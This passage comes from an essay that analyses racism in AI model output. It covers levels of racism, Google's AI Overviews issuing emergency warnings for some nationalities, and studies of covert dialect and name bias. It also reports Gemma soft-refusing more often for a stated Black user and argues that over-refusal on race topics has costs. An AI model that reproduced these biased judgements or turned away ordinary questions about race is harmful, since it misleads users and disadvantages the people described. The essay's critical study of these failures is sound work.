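- **Personally mediated racism** is prejudice and discrimination. Prejudice means making different assumptions about people's abilities, motives and intentions according to their race, and discrimination means acting differently towards them. Either can be unintentional. This is the level usually called interpersonal.
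- **Internalised racism** is the acceptance, by members of a stigmatised race, of negative messages about their own abilities and worth.

She explains how they fit together with a story about a gardener who has one flower box with rich soil and another with poor, rocky soil. The gardener prefers red flowers to pink, so she plants the red seeds in the rich soil and the pink seeds in the poor soil. The red flowers flourish. The weakest pink ones die, and the strongest grow only to a middling height. Each year the flowers drop their seeds into the soil they grew in, and the same thing happens again. After ten years the gardener looks at the two boxes and decides that she was right to prefer red.

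Institutionalised racism is the original separation of the seeds, the boxes that keep the soils apart, and the gardener's failure to improve the poor soil. Personally mediated racism occurs when she plucks the pink blossoms before they can go to seed, or pulls up a seedling that grew from a pink seed blown into the rich soil. Internalised racism occurs when the pink flowers refuse pollen that a bee brings from another pink flower because they would rather have pollen from a red one.

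Jones then considers remedies. Telling the pink flowers that pink is beautiful might make them feel better, and a workshop might persuade the gardener to stop plucking them, but neither would improve the soil. Jones concludes that institutionalised racism is the most fundamental level, and that once people address it, the other two "may cure themselves over time".

The story is an allegory, so it clarifies her claim but can't prove it. Even in the story, prejudice came first, because the gardener preferred red before she planted anything. The claim is more convincing as an explanation of why an inequality persists than of how it began. Blum sees no need to treat any one form as the foundation of the rest. In his view, racist institutions encourage personal prejudice, which makes people slower to change the institutions.

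Suppose the gardener trains a program on ten years of records and uses it to decide which seeds should get the good soil. The program correctly predicts that red flowers will grow taller. If she plants according to that prediction, the pink flowers will stay in the rocky soil for another year, and next year's records will show the same difference in height.

### From three levels to five forms

Jones calls institutionalised racism "structural" because custom, practice and law have built it in, so there may be no identifiable perpetrator. Later writers often use "institutional racism" for unequal treatment or outcomes that come from one organisation's rules and routines, and "structural racism" for inequality that many institutions and conditions produce together, such as when poor schools, segregated housing and biased hiring each make the others worse. The distinction is useful for AI because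 a bank can change its own hiring software but not the schools its applicants went to.

The fifth form is the microaggression, a brief and often unintended slight that conveys a demeaning message about someone's race. Jones lists "surprise at competence" among her examples of personally mediated racism, so microaggressions are a kind of interpersonal racism. They are worth listing separately because each one is small and easy to deny, and the harm may come from repetition.

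| Form | Who acts | Where the harm lands | Can anyone name a perpetrator? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | One person or party | The person or group they mistreat | Usually | A single act, though its effects may last |
| Microaggression | One party, often unaware of it | The person who notices the slight | Yes, but the slight is easy to deny | Moments, but often repeated |
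| Internalised | The person harmed, after absorbing others' messages | Their self-worth and choices | Rarely | Often years |
| Institutional | An organisation, through its rules | Everyone the rules disadvantage | The organisation, but often no individual | As long as the rules do |
| Structural | Many institutions together | A whole group's life chances | No single one | Often generations |

"Who acts" can be unclear for a model's output, because the model produces the words but the party responsible may be the user who sends them, the company that deploys the model or the developer who trained it.

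The table doesn't rank the forms by severity, and how form affects severity is a separate question. A racist murder is interpersonal, while some institutional wrongs are fairly mild. Blum mentions school lunch programmes that rely heavily on milk, although many African American children can't digest it well. He wouldn't necessarily call this racism, but it is a routine that serves one racial group worse. He also argues that individual prejudice and unjust inequality don't belong on a single scale of moral concern, because they are wrong for different reasons. Internalised racism is the hardest to place on such a scale, because it is an effect of other people's racism.

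### One letter under each form

The same two words in the reference letter can belong to any of the five forms, depending on what happens to them.

The professor doesn't notice the phrase and sends the student a copy. The student reads that her fluency was a surprise, a remark she has heard many times. This is a microaggression, but in another context it might not be. If she had been learning English for only six months, "surprisingly" might refer to that. One can check by giving the model the same notes many times with a typically white name and counting how often the word appears.

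Suppose the professor does notice, and leaves the phrase in because she thinks Black students are generally poor speakers. She then recommends a less able white student for a job that involves presentations. This is more serious interpersonal racism, because she has acted on a prejudice and the Black student has lost an opportunity. The model's draft may have made her existing prejudice look reasonable.

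The letter becomes part of internalised racism if the student comes to believe it. After enough remarks like this one, she might conclude that people like her aren't natural speakers and stop applying for jobs that involve speaking. The phrase alone isn't internalised racism, because she could also dismiss it and apply anyway.

If the university's careers office uses the model for every reference, the pattern across letters matters more than any single letter. The model might describe white students as "articulate" and Black students as "surprisingly articulate", and employers might invite fewer of the Black students to interview. No student could discover this pattern from her own letter, and every member of staff might object to it if they knew, but it would still be institutional racism.

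Structural racism would require many universities to use similar tools, and employers to screen the letters with software that has learned to prefer praise without reservations. Black graduates would then earn less and could afford fewer homes near good schools. Their children would start with worse prospects, and some would face the same disadvantage when they needed reference letters themselves.

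## Interpersonal racism in model output

Most people who call a chatbot racist mean that it has insulted or mistreated someone because of race. Jones lists five forms of this kind of racism. For each form, the table gives one of her examples and an invented example of what a language model might write.

| Manifestation | One of Jones's examples | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect | Not telling someone about their options | Describes one type of mortgage to a customer who mentions being Nigerian, and three to everyone else |
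| Suspicion | A shopkeeper's vigilance | Advises a user to lock up her jewellery because the new cleaner is Romanian |
| Devaluation | Stifling someone's aspirations | Suggests that a Black pupil who wants to study medicine consider something easier |
| Scapegoating | A white person falsely blaming a Black man for a crime | Blames a town's housing shortage on one immigrant group |
| Dehumanisation | Hate crimes | Calls a group of refugees a "swarm" |

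The pupil can at least read the bad advice and argue with it, but the cleaner never sees what the model wrote about her. She may only notice that her employer has started locking drawers. The best-documented recent case also involves suspicion of someone who isn't using the model.

### The "I'm alone with" searches

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed odd responses to searches about being alone with people from certain groups in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, tested this on 20 August by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The summary advised anyone in immediate danger or feeling unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. It added that being alone with another person is only a concern for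 someone who feels threatened, then again suggested leaving or calling for help. "I'm alone with an Indian" produced similar advice. According to Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, Google's model suggested making a cup of tea when the person was British.

Other people ran similar searches about other groups. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra describes getting a warning for "am alone with a muslim" but not for a Christian or a Hindu. Screenshots covered in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* showed a similar contrast between the results for a Muslim and an Israeli. On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. The summary for an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to one's intuition, and the summary for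 an Algerian gave the number for the police in its second sentence.

The racism is in the contrast between the warning and what the user had said about the other person, which was only where he came from. Taken alone, the advice is hard to fault, since anyone in danger should call for help, and a toxicity classifier would probably pass every sentence. If the user believes the warning, she may avoid a harmless colleague or call the police about him.

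The French technology site Next then tried similar prompts on Google's Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Saliou (2026) reports in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* that all three, to varying degrees, favoured the Western nationalities tested and were less favourable to several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for Romani people, as dangerous. Saliou attributes this to widespread anti-Roma racism. The word may have mattered too, because a model could have learned worse associations with "gitans" than with "Roms", the more neutral term.

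The comparison between the chatbots isn't quite even. Hajdari notes that Gemini reacted to the bare statement, but that Next had to turn it into a question before ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer. A user who never asks whether somebody is dangerous is therefore less likely to get this kind of answer from ChatGPT or Claude.

### Google's explanation and its fix

Google replied on X on 20 August that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said the answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

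That explains why a warning appeared, but "I'm alone with a Brit" contains the same word and drew no warning. A threshold could explain the difference. If the software adds emergency advice whenever it estimates the chance of danger at 5% or more, "alone" might bring the estimate to 4.5% for a Briton, while a learned stereotype brings it to 5.5% for an Algerian. That one percentage point would determine whether the advice appears. Such a threshold would also produce false warnings unrelated to race. Shopifreaks reports that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still drew the warning after the nationality searches had become neutral.

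A month earlier, Google had given another explanation when people complained that AI Overviews answered differently when asked whether it was OK to want only a white doctor or only a Black doctor. It blamed the websites the summary had drawn on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Retrieved pages, a safety flag and the model's training could all contribute to the same answer.

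Google's fix was only partial. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, reported by 25 August that Google had corrected the answers, and Hajdari cites a HuffPost check by 26 August in which the same prompts produced only generic replies or requests for more context. But Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, found that when the Italian fact-checking site Facta tried about 45 nationalities in Italian on 26 and 27 August, five drew an identical warning with two emergency numbers. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that summaries in Russian still changed with ethnicity. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, so its report of an American company's failure deserves some caution, though it is consistent with Facta's results.

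| Language and date | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| English, around 20 August | African, Indian, Pakistani, Muslim | British, Christian, Hindu |
| French, 23 August | Algerian | Italian |
| Italian, 26–27 August | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, white, Christian | German, Norwegian, Israeli, Indian, Chinese, Black, Muslim |
| Russian, reported 2 October | Avar (a people of the Caucasus) | Belarusian, Uzbek, Ukrainian |

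The targets changed with the language. Albanians and Moroccans are two of the largest immigrant groups in Italy, and people from the Caucasus face widespread prejudice in Russia. This suggests that the model, or the pages it retrieved, supplied local stereotypes instead of translating one English set. The variation also makes a general fix harder, because correcting the English answers may not help someone searching in Italian. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that multilingual models link words across languages in unintuitive ways, which makes their failures difficult to find and fix. In their example, a model may associate "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for it can be an insult.

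### What spot checks can and cannot show

A genuine screenshot proves that a product can give a certain answer, but it doesn't show how often the product does so. Mitra expects Google's results to differ by place, time and user, and thinks the company may also be choosing at random among possible answers.

Random variation alone can produce convincing evidence of racism. If Google showed a warning on 20% of searches at random, regardless of nationality, someone who compared one African nationality with one Western one would have a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of seeing a warning only for the African one. If 1,000 people tried it, about 160 would have a screenshot that looked racist and another 160 would have the reverse, and these are the screenshots people post. Users of X shared warnings about white people and Christians to rebut the charge of racism, and Facta reproduced both in Italian. Hajdari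 also mentions a search about a Haitian that returned a sensible answer, that nationality made no difference.

Facta's test is better because it covered 45 nationalities and reported the harmless answers too. The five warnings look like a pattern, though they could still be chance. If 15 of the 45 nationalities commonly face prejudice in Italy, five randomly placed warnings would all fall among those 15 only about once in 400 tries. The 15 is a guess, and picking the groups after seeing the results would exaggerate the pattern. Facta also asked about women from a man's point of view, and only an Albanian woman drew a warning, so the summaries seem to have combined a stereotype about origin with one about men.

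The warnings for "white" and "Christian" don't disprove that pattern. Google may already have corrected its answers to the searches that drew the most complaints, such as the one about Muslims, and left the others unchanged, but nobody outside the company can tell from the answers whether it did.

Measuring the gap properly would take many more searches. A tester needs around 200 searches per nationality to reliably distinguish a 10% warning rate for one from a 20% rate for another, which comes to 9,000 searches for Facta's list.

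### From GPT-3 to current models

Researchers have used repeated prompts to test language models for bias since at least 2021, when Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou published *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke, 100 times. In 66 of the continuations, the Muslims were involved in violence. Adding positive adjectives to the prompt lowered the rate to 20% at best, still above the rate for other religious groups. The margin of error on the 66% is about nine percentage points, so the high rate isn't due to chance, but it applies only to one phrase and a model from 2020.

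Tests of newer models are broader, but they don't yield a comparable number. StereoTales, a study by the AI safety company Giskard, tested 23 models, including ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in ten languages. All of them reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026). This is good evidence that no leading developer has eliminated the problem, but it doesn't distinguish a model that stereotypes people in one answer out of 10,000 from one that does so in every third answer.

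*Algorithmic Racism in Contemporary AI* (2026), a self-described exploratory thesis from the University of Chicago, compared four chatbots using structured prompts and automated queries. Grok showed explicit racial bias in politically charged output, Gemini was inconsistent, and ChatGPT and Claude were more likely to deflect direct questions about race. The results are more useful for showing how the chatbots differ than for estimating how often any of them fails.

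Neither study gives the chance that an ordinary user will get an overtly racist answer from a current model. That chance is probably small, and measuring a small rate takes many answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 answers, none of them racist. That is too many for people to read, so software has to grade them, and it makes mistakes. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the sample would contain about three racist answers. A grader that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless answers would add about 300 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged answers to find the three racist ones.

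### A racist character in a story

Graders also have to distinguish between asserting a racist view and mentioning one. For example, a novelist might ask a model for a scene in 1930s Alabama in which a sheriff turns a Black family away from a public meeting. The sheriff's lines will be racist if the scene is convincing, but they express the character's opinions, so a grader would be wrong to mark the scene as racist output.

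The fictional frame doesn't excuse everything, though. If the narrator describes the family with the same contempt as the sheriff does, the story itself demeans them. Some requests are only nominally fiction, such as one for a two-page speech by "a character" about why some race is inferior, with no plot and nobody to answer it. One rough test is to delete the character's name and see whether the text would work as a leaflet, as this speech would. The sheriff's dialogue wouldn't make sense without the scene around it.

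### A true statistic without context

An accurate statistic can still mislead. Suppose that in a given year, two in 10,000 people from one ethnic group commit a violent crime, compared with one in 10,000 from another. Model output describing the first group as "twice as likely" to be violent would be accurate, but 9,998 of every 10,000 people in that group commit no violent crime that year, and the two groups' risks differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. A difference this small can't justify giving emergency advice about a man from the first group but suggesting a cup of tea for a man from the second.

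The number may also measure something other than what it seems to. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 200 who carry illegal drugs. If the police search a random 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will catch about 10 people in the first and 20 in the second. Members of the second group are then arrested twice as often, even though they carry drugs at the same rate.

Whether a model should give racial statistics also depends on what the user asked. A criminology student who wants arrest rates by race should get them, with a note on what arrests do and don't measure. A landlord who asks whether to let a flat to a particular Black applicant should not get the same figures, because offering them as an answer implies that they are a reason to turn him down. A rule that always banned or always allowed such figures would be wrong in one of these cases.

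### The cost of refusing to discuss race

A developer can make overt racism rarer by having the model avoid the subject of race. The Chicago thesis found a drawback to this even where harmful stereotypes were absent. It argues that companies' safety measures can flatten how models represent people, and describes a trade-off between filtering and diversity of representation. Google had a related problem in 2024, when its Gemini tool produced images that *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) called a "racial rewriting of history". A text model can also distort the past by leaving race out of it.

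The AI Overviews fix carries a similar risk. Someone who types "I'm alone with an Algerian and he won't let me leave" needs the police number immediately. If Google had switched off emergency advice whenever a search named a nationality, it would have removed the racist contrast but also withheld the number from that person. A better rule would base emergency advice on the danger described, whatever nationality is named.

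How cautious a model should be depends partly on how many legitimate questions it receives. Suppose users send 50,000 ordinary questions about race and 1,000 requests for racist text. A strict model that refuses 99% of the racist requests and 20% of the ordinary questions gives 10 racist answers and turns away 10,000 ordinary questions. A looser model that refuses 95% and 2% gives 50 racist answers and turns away 1,000 ordinary questions. The strict model therefore prevents 40 racist answers but refuses 9,000 more ordinary questions. That might be a good trade if the 40 answers were calls for violence, and a bad one if they were feeble jokes. A developer who publishes only the refusal rate for racist requests makes the strict model look better than it is.

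Refusals also affect some users more than others. People who face racism have more reason to ask about it, and the two open models described earlier refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. If a Black tenant asks whether a landlord's excuse sounds like discrimination and the model politely changes the subject, the tenant has received the poor service that Jones lists under disrespect.

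## Covert racism triggered by names and dialect

A model can treat people worse because a name or dialect suggests their race, even when nobody has mentioned race. A single answer rarely reveals this covert racism, so testers give the model two versions of the same text, with different names or dialects, and compare its answers.

### How a matched-guise test works

Sociolinguists developed the matched-guise test to study people. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge each speaker's character. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings, so a difference in the ratings can't come from the voice.

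Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models and started the line of research described here. One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English (AAE), and its partner begins "I am so happy" in standard American English. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is:

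q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard text)]

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the AAE text and 0.2% after the standard English text. The log ratio is then 0.41. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with AAE than with standard English, and a negative average means the reverse.

The pairs came from 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard English. Pairs are better for isolating the effect of dialect, but job applicants also differ in what they write about. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which are closer to what a hiring tool would read. The two versions gave similar results overall, so the main figures combine them.

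A test with names works the same way. The tester keeps the rest of the text and swaps "Emily" for "Lakisha". This isolates race slightly less well, because a name can also suggest someone's age or class.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now obsolete. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, the first in 1933, in which Americans chose five words from a list to describe an ethnic group. For GPT-2 and two other early models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Participants in those studies also chose some kinder words, such as "musical", but the models' other associations were all negative, such as "dirty" and "rude".

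When prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, including "brilliant", while its strongest associations with African American English were all negative.

The models also matched AAE with less prestigious jobs. They associated it least with occupations such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. They were also slightly less likely to match AAE with any job. The average score was −0.046, which makes a job title about 4.5% less probable after a text in AAE.

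In another experiment, the prompt described a trial in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the standard ones. When the defendant was described as having committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the standard ones. The texts were the same tweets about everyday life and had no bearing on guilt, so dialect should have made no difference. These percentages don't predict what a model would do with a real case file. Finding out whether such prejudice changes who gets a job, a loan or medical care requires audits of those decisions.

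Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was post-trained with human feedback. Favourability runs from −2 to 2. "Stereotype boost" is how much more the cue (the word "Black" or the dialect) raised the probability of the 1933 stereotypes than of other adjectives. The boost values here are converted from log ratios.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
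| Favourability when the text is in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype boost when the prompt names Black people | 14% | −11% |
| Stereotype boost when the text is in AAE | 17% | 21% |

The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, while the small changes in the covert ones were not statistically significant. The comparison therefore supports Hofmann and colleagues' claim that the gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew, but not their remark that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice.

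### Nineteen newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models between January and March 2026. For each judgement, a model read a text and answered a yes-or-no question about the writer, such as whether the person was hireable. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Although newer models have since overtaken them, these models are much closer to current ones than GPT-4 is.

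To test names, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions containing almost nothing relevant to the 39 questions in the test. In one, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. He inserted 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups, and compared each minority name with a white name of the same gender on every question. To test dialect, he made AAE versions of 15 self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English, applying features such as "ain't" and a dropped "is".

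The gaps below are differences in the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Cue and question | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction | Models in which it was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE: professional tone | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| AAE: educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| AAE: hireable | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| AAE: intelligent | −17.9 | 16 | 11 |
| AAE: angry | +15.3 | 19 | 9 |
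| Black name: hireable | +3.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Black name: self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
| Black name: aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Arab name: hireable | +7.6 | 19 | 12 |
| Asian name: intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian name: confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Hispanic name: poor | +2.2 | 18 | 1 |

The dialect gaps are large. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme model, judged 94% of the standard texts professional and none of the AAE ones. Its answers also linked 22% of the AAE texts with prison and 27% with drug use, compared with 0% and 0.4% of the standard texts.

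The name gaps are mostly small, and counting the models that show them can make them sound larger. Although 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, the average gap was about one extra "yes" in 80 answers, and it was statistically significant in only one model. All 19 models leaned towards Black names on hireability, but none significantly. The preference for Arab names is better established, because it was significant in 12 models.

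Agreement in direction is still informative. If each model's direction were a coin toss, at least 18 of the 19 would agree on a given question only about once in 13,000 tries. But the models aren't independent, because they were trained on much of the same web text and were all given the same introductions and names. An odd choice of name could therefore push all 19 the same way. For example, Törnberg's names for Black women include Bessie and Hattie, which may suggest an old woman, and his names for Arab men include Rajesh, which is Indian.

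Five models showed no significant dialect gap on hireability, even though the average gap was 30 points, partly because the test used only 15 pairs of introductions. The names test had up to 3,000 comparisons per question for most models, enough to detect much smaller differences. Even so, only 116 of its 2,964 results were significant, compared with 121 of 304 for dialect.

A name is one word in an introduction, while dialect changes the grammar throughout, so dialect is a much stronger cue. A stronger reaction to dialect therefore doesn't prove that the models are more prejudiced against a dialect than against a race.

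### Stated identity and side-by-side comparison

A prompt can signal a user's race through dialect or state it outright. Haq and Saldías compared the two, and the refusals described earlier differ by which kind of prompt the model received. Qwen never refused, so all 1,743 refusals came from Gemma. Only 38 of them rejected the request outright. In the other 1,705, Gemma failed to do the task in some softer way, such as by asking for the full prompt. The table shows these soft refusals for each kind of prompt, out of about 2,200 requests each.

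| What Gemma received | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| "I'm Black Male", standard English | 630 |
| The same statement with "White" or "Singaporean" (average) | 424 |
| Instruction in AAE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Instruction in standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Instruction in Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

Most of the fall from 630 refusals to 116 seems to come from leaving out the personal statement rather than from dialect, since plain standard English without the statement drew 95. The statement also gave the user's job and asked for help, and this wording may have caused some of the refusals, because they were common even when the user claimed to be white. The racial effect is the additional refusals for the Black user compared with the white user, which Haq and Saldías estimate at 7.5 percentage points after adjusting for the difficulty of each request.

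The result also depends on whether a model reads one text at a time or two together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets from the same 2,019 pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first alone and then next to its partner. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

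Even when the models rated tweets separately, they scored the standard versions as more articulate, with an effect size (d) of about 0.6 to 0.7. When they rated the versions side by side, the gaps grew for most traits, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Additional Llama models didn't consistently show this increase.

Even a small gap in scores can matter because employers often rank applicants. Suppose a model scores applications in African American English (AAE) 0.1 lower than equally good ones in standard English. Few people will lose out if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3, but if the employer always picks the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal applications, the one in AAE will lose every time. Reading applications side by side may also widen the gap. It may have widened the dialect gaps Törnberg found, since his models read texts in batches of ten that mixed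 the two dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues then labelled each tweet with its dialect. In side-by-side tests, the labels widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. They say this contradicts the earlier finding that models respond more favourably when race is explicit, but the labels identified dialect rather than race. A model that has learned not to disparage Black people may still disparage their dialect.

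### Does post-training hide prejudice?

Hofmann and colleagues argue that post-training hides a model's racism without removing it. They say models first learn this racism in pretraining, from text that openly disparages Black Americans and mocks the way some of them speak. This part of their argument is well supported, since GPT-3 had both overt and covert stereotypes before any human feedback, and caricatures of African American English in web text are a likely source of the covert ones.

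The next step in the argument is that developers train and test mainly against overt racism. Hofmann and colleagues say that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Their claim covers datasets available by 2024, and outsiders can't check what companies use for their newest models. Human feedback could even make the problem worse, because the reward models described earlier scored answers less accurately when the text was in AAE.

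The comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is consistent with the claim that training against overt racism doesn't also reduce covert racism, but it used only nine prompts. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that covert favourability could have improved by up to half a point, which would be more than half the overt improvement.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, on two versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in post-training. In explicit prompts, the models had to say whether they agreed with linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. In implicit prompts, they had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut the explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the share of implicit answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

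Sun and colleagues think that the post-trained model read "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racism had no effect. To test this, they recorded a smaller Llama 3 model's internal activity while it processed a phrase about race, then inserted that activity into the model. Negative pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training that taught the model to read the words as races reduced them to 42.4%.

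This is good evidence that post-training can fail when a model doesn't detect that race is involved. It is weaker evidence of prejudice against people, because English has many phrases like "black mark" and "black market". When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the larger model paired the Black name with the negative word 38.5% of the time, which is less often than chance.

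Even if all these steps hold, "hides" may be the wrong word, because it suggests that training has covered up a single underlying prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues also describe covert and overt stereotypes as fundamentally different kinds of bias. If they are right, training against overt racism has left covert racism unchanged. "Hides" does describe the effect on an auditor, who may see good results on questions about Black people and conclude that the model isn't racist.

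This evidence doesn't show what post-training did to the newer models, because Törnberg tested only finished versions. His results for names suggest a different explanation, that developers overcorrected. In hiring experiments, human employers call back applicants with minority names less often, but the models he tested tended to favor Black and Arab names. He suggests that post-training focused most on the bias that outsiders could most easily check, and corrected it too far.

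The results for Black names fit the overcorrection explanation fairly well. Most models rated people with these names as less self-disciplined and less ambitious, yet all 19 rated them as slightly more hireable, so generally higher ratings can't explain the advantage. They could explain it for Arab names, which most models also rated as more intelligent and more ambitious. Hispanic names fit poorly because they had no hireability advantage (−0.1 points on average), although a developer correcting for racial discrimination in hiring would presumably have included them. Overcorrection remains a guess without results from earlier versions of the models.

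If the guess is right, post-training can change judgements based on indirect signs of race, because a name is also an indirect sign. Dialect prejudice would then persist mainly because developers haven't worked on it, though reducing it may not be easy. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects shrank for laziness and incoherence but grew for intelligence and articulation.

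### Register and artificial dialect

Some of the dialect gap may reflect conventions about formality rather than race. "Ain't" is informal in most written English, and a model may rate it as unprofessional for that reason. Törnberg replies that AAE is fully rule-governed and that nothing in linguistics justifies the penalty. This is true, but the question was whether the tone was professional, which depends partly on employers' conventions. Formality does much less to explain why a model would link the writer with prison.

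Models may also be biased against any non-standard dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects such as Bavarian. All ten associated dialect writers with negative traits, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave them jobs that need less education. Germans in earlier surveys had at least thought of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models tended to associate them with unfriendliness. Neither informality nor race is a good explanation, because the articles weren't slangy and Bavarians aren't a racial minority in Germany. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) cites work showing that models do worse on reasoning tests written in Appalachian, Southern, Indian and Singaporean English.

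Hofmann and colleagues anticipated both objections by also running their test on Appalachian English, which most of its speakers learn in largely white communities, and on text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against departures from standard English adequately explained the stereotypes about AAE. Törnberg had no such controls, so his study can't show how much of the gap in the newer models is specific to AAE.

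The AAE in some tests may also be unrealistic. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often found grammatical mistakes and stereotypes in AAE written by models. People make mistakes too, and the AAE instruction that Haq and Saldías print contains "hit with a me a quick", which is wrong in any dialect. A model may rate such text lower because it is garbled. Törnberg applied his nine features wherever the grammar allowed, so his text may contain more of them than a real speaker would use. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produced stronger stereotypes.

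Artificial dialect can't explain the results from real tweets, because there the African American English (AAE) is the original and the standard English is the translation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial AAE understates the effects of real AAE, so using it may even make prejudice look smaller. The paper also found that models tend to turn AAE into standard English. In its collection of 17,479 real tweets, six models gave the AAE and standard versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, which shows inconsistency but not necessarily hostility.

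A better test would use texts by native speakers and compare more than two versions of each. The figures here are invented:

| Version of the same introduction | Judged hireable |
|---|---|
| Formal standard English | 80% |
| Informal standard English | 70% |
| Appalachian English | 62% |
| African American English | 50% |

In this example, informality accounts for 10 of the 30 points in the gap, a general prejudice against dialects for 8, and something specific to AAE for 12. A Black applicant who writes in AAE loses all 30. If the job doesn't require formal writing, the employer has no good reason to deduct any of those points.

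## Microaggressions in model output

Users can usually see a microaggression in a model's output, unlike a hiring score, which stays inside the software. But they may still be unsure whether the remark was a slight.

### From Pierce to Sue

Chester Pierce, a Harvard psychiatrist, coined the word "microaggression" in 1970 for the small put-downs that Black Americans experienced from white people. He thought their cumulative effect kept Black people "psychologically accepting of the disenfranchised state" (quoted in Lilienfeld, 2017, *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence*). Pierce and colleagues later described the exchanges as often automatic and non-verbal. Text can't reproduce non-verbal behavior such as avoiding eye contact, so only part of what Pierce described has an equivalent in a chatbot's output.

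Few researchers used the term "microaggression" until *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life* (Sue, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2007) brought it into mainstream psychology. The paper counts both deliberate and unintended slights as microaggressions and distinguishes three forms.

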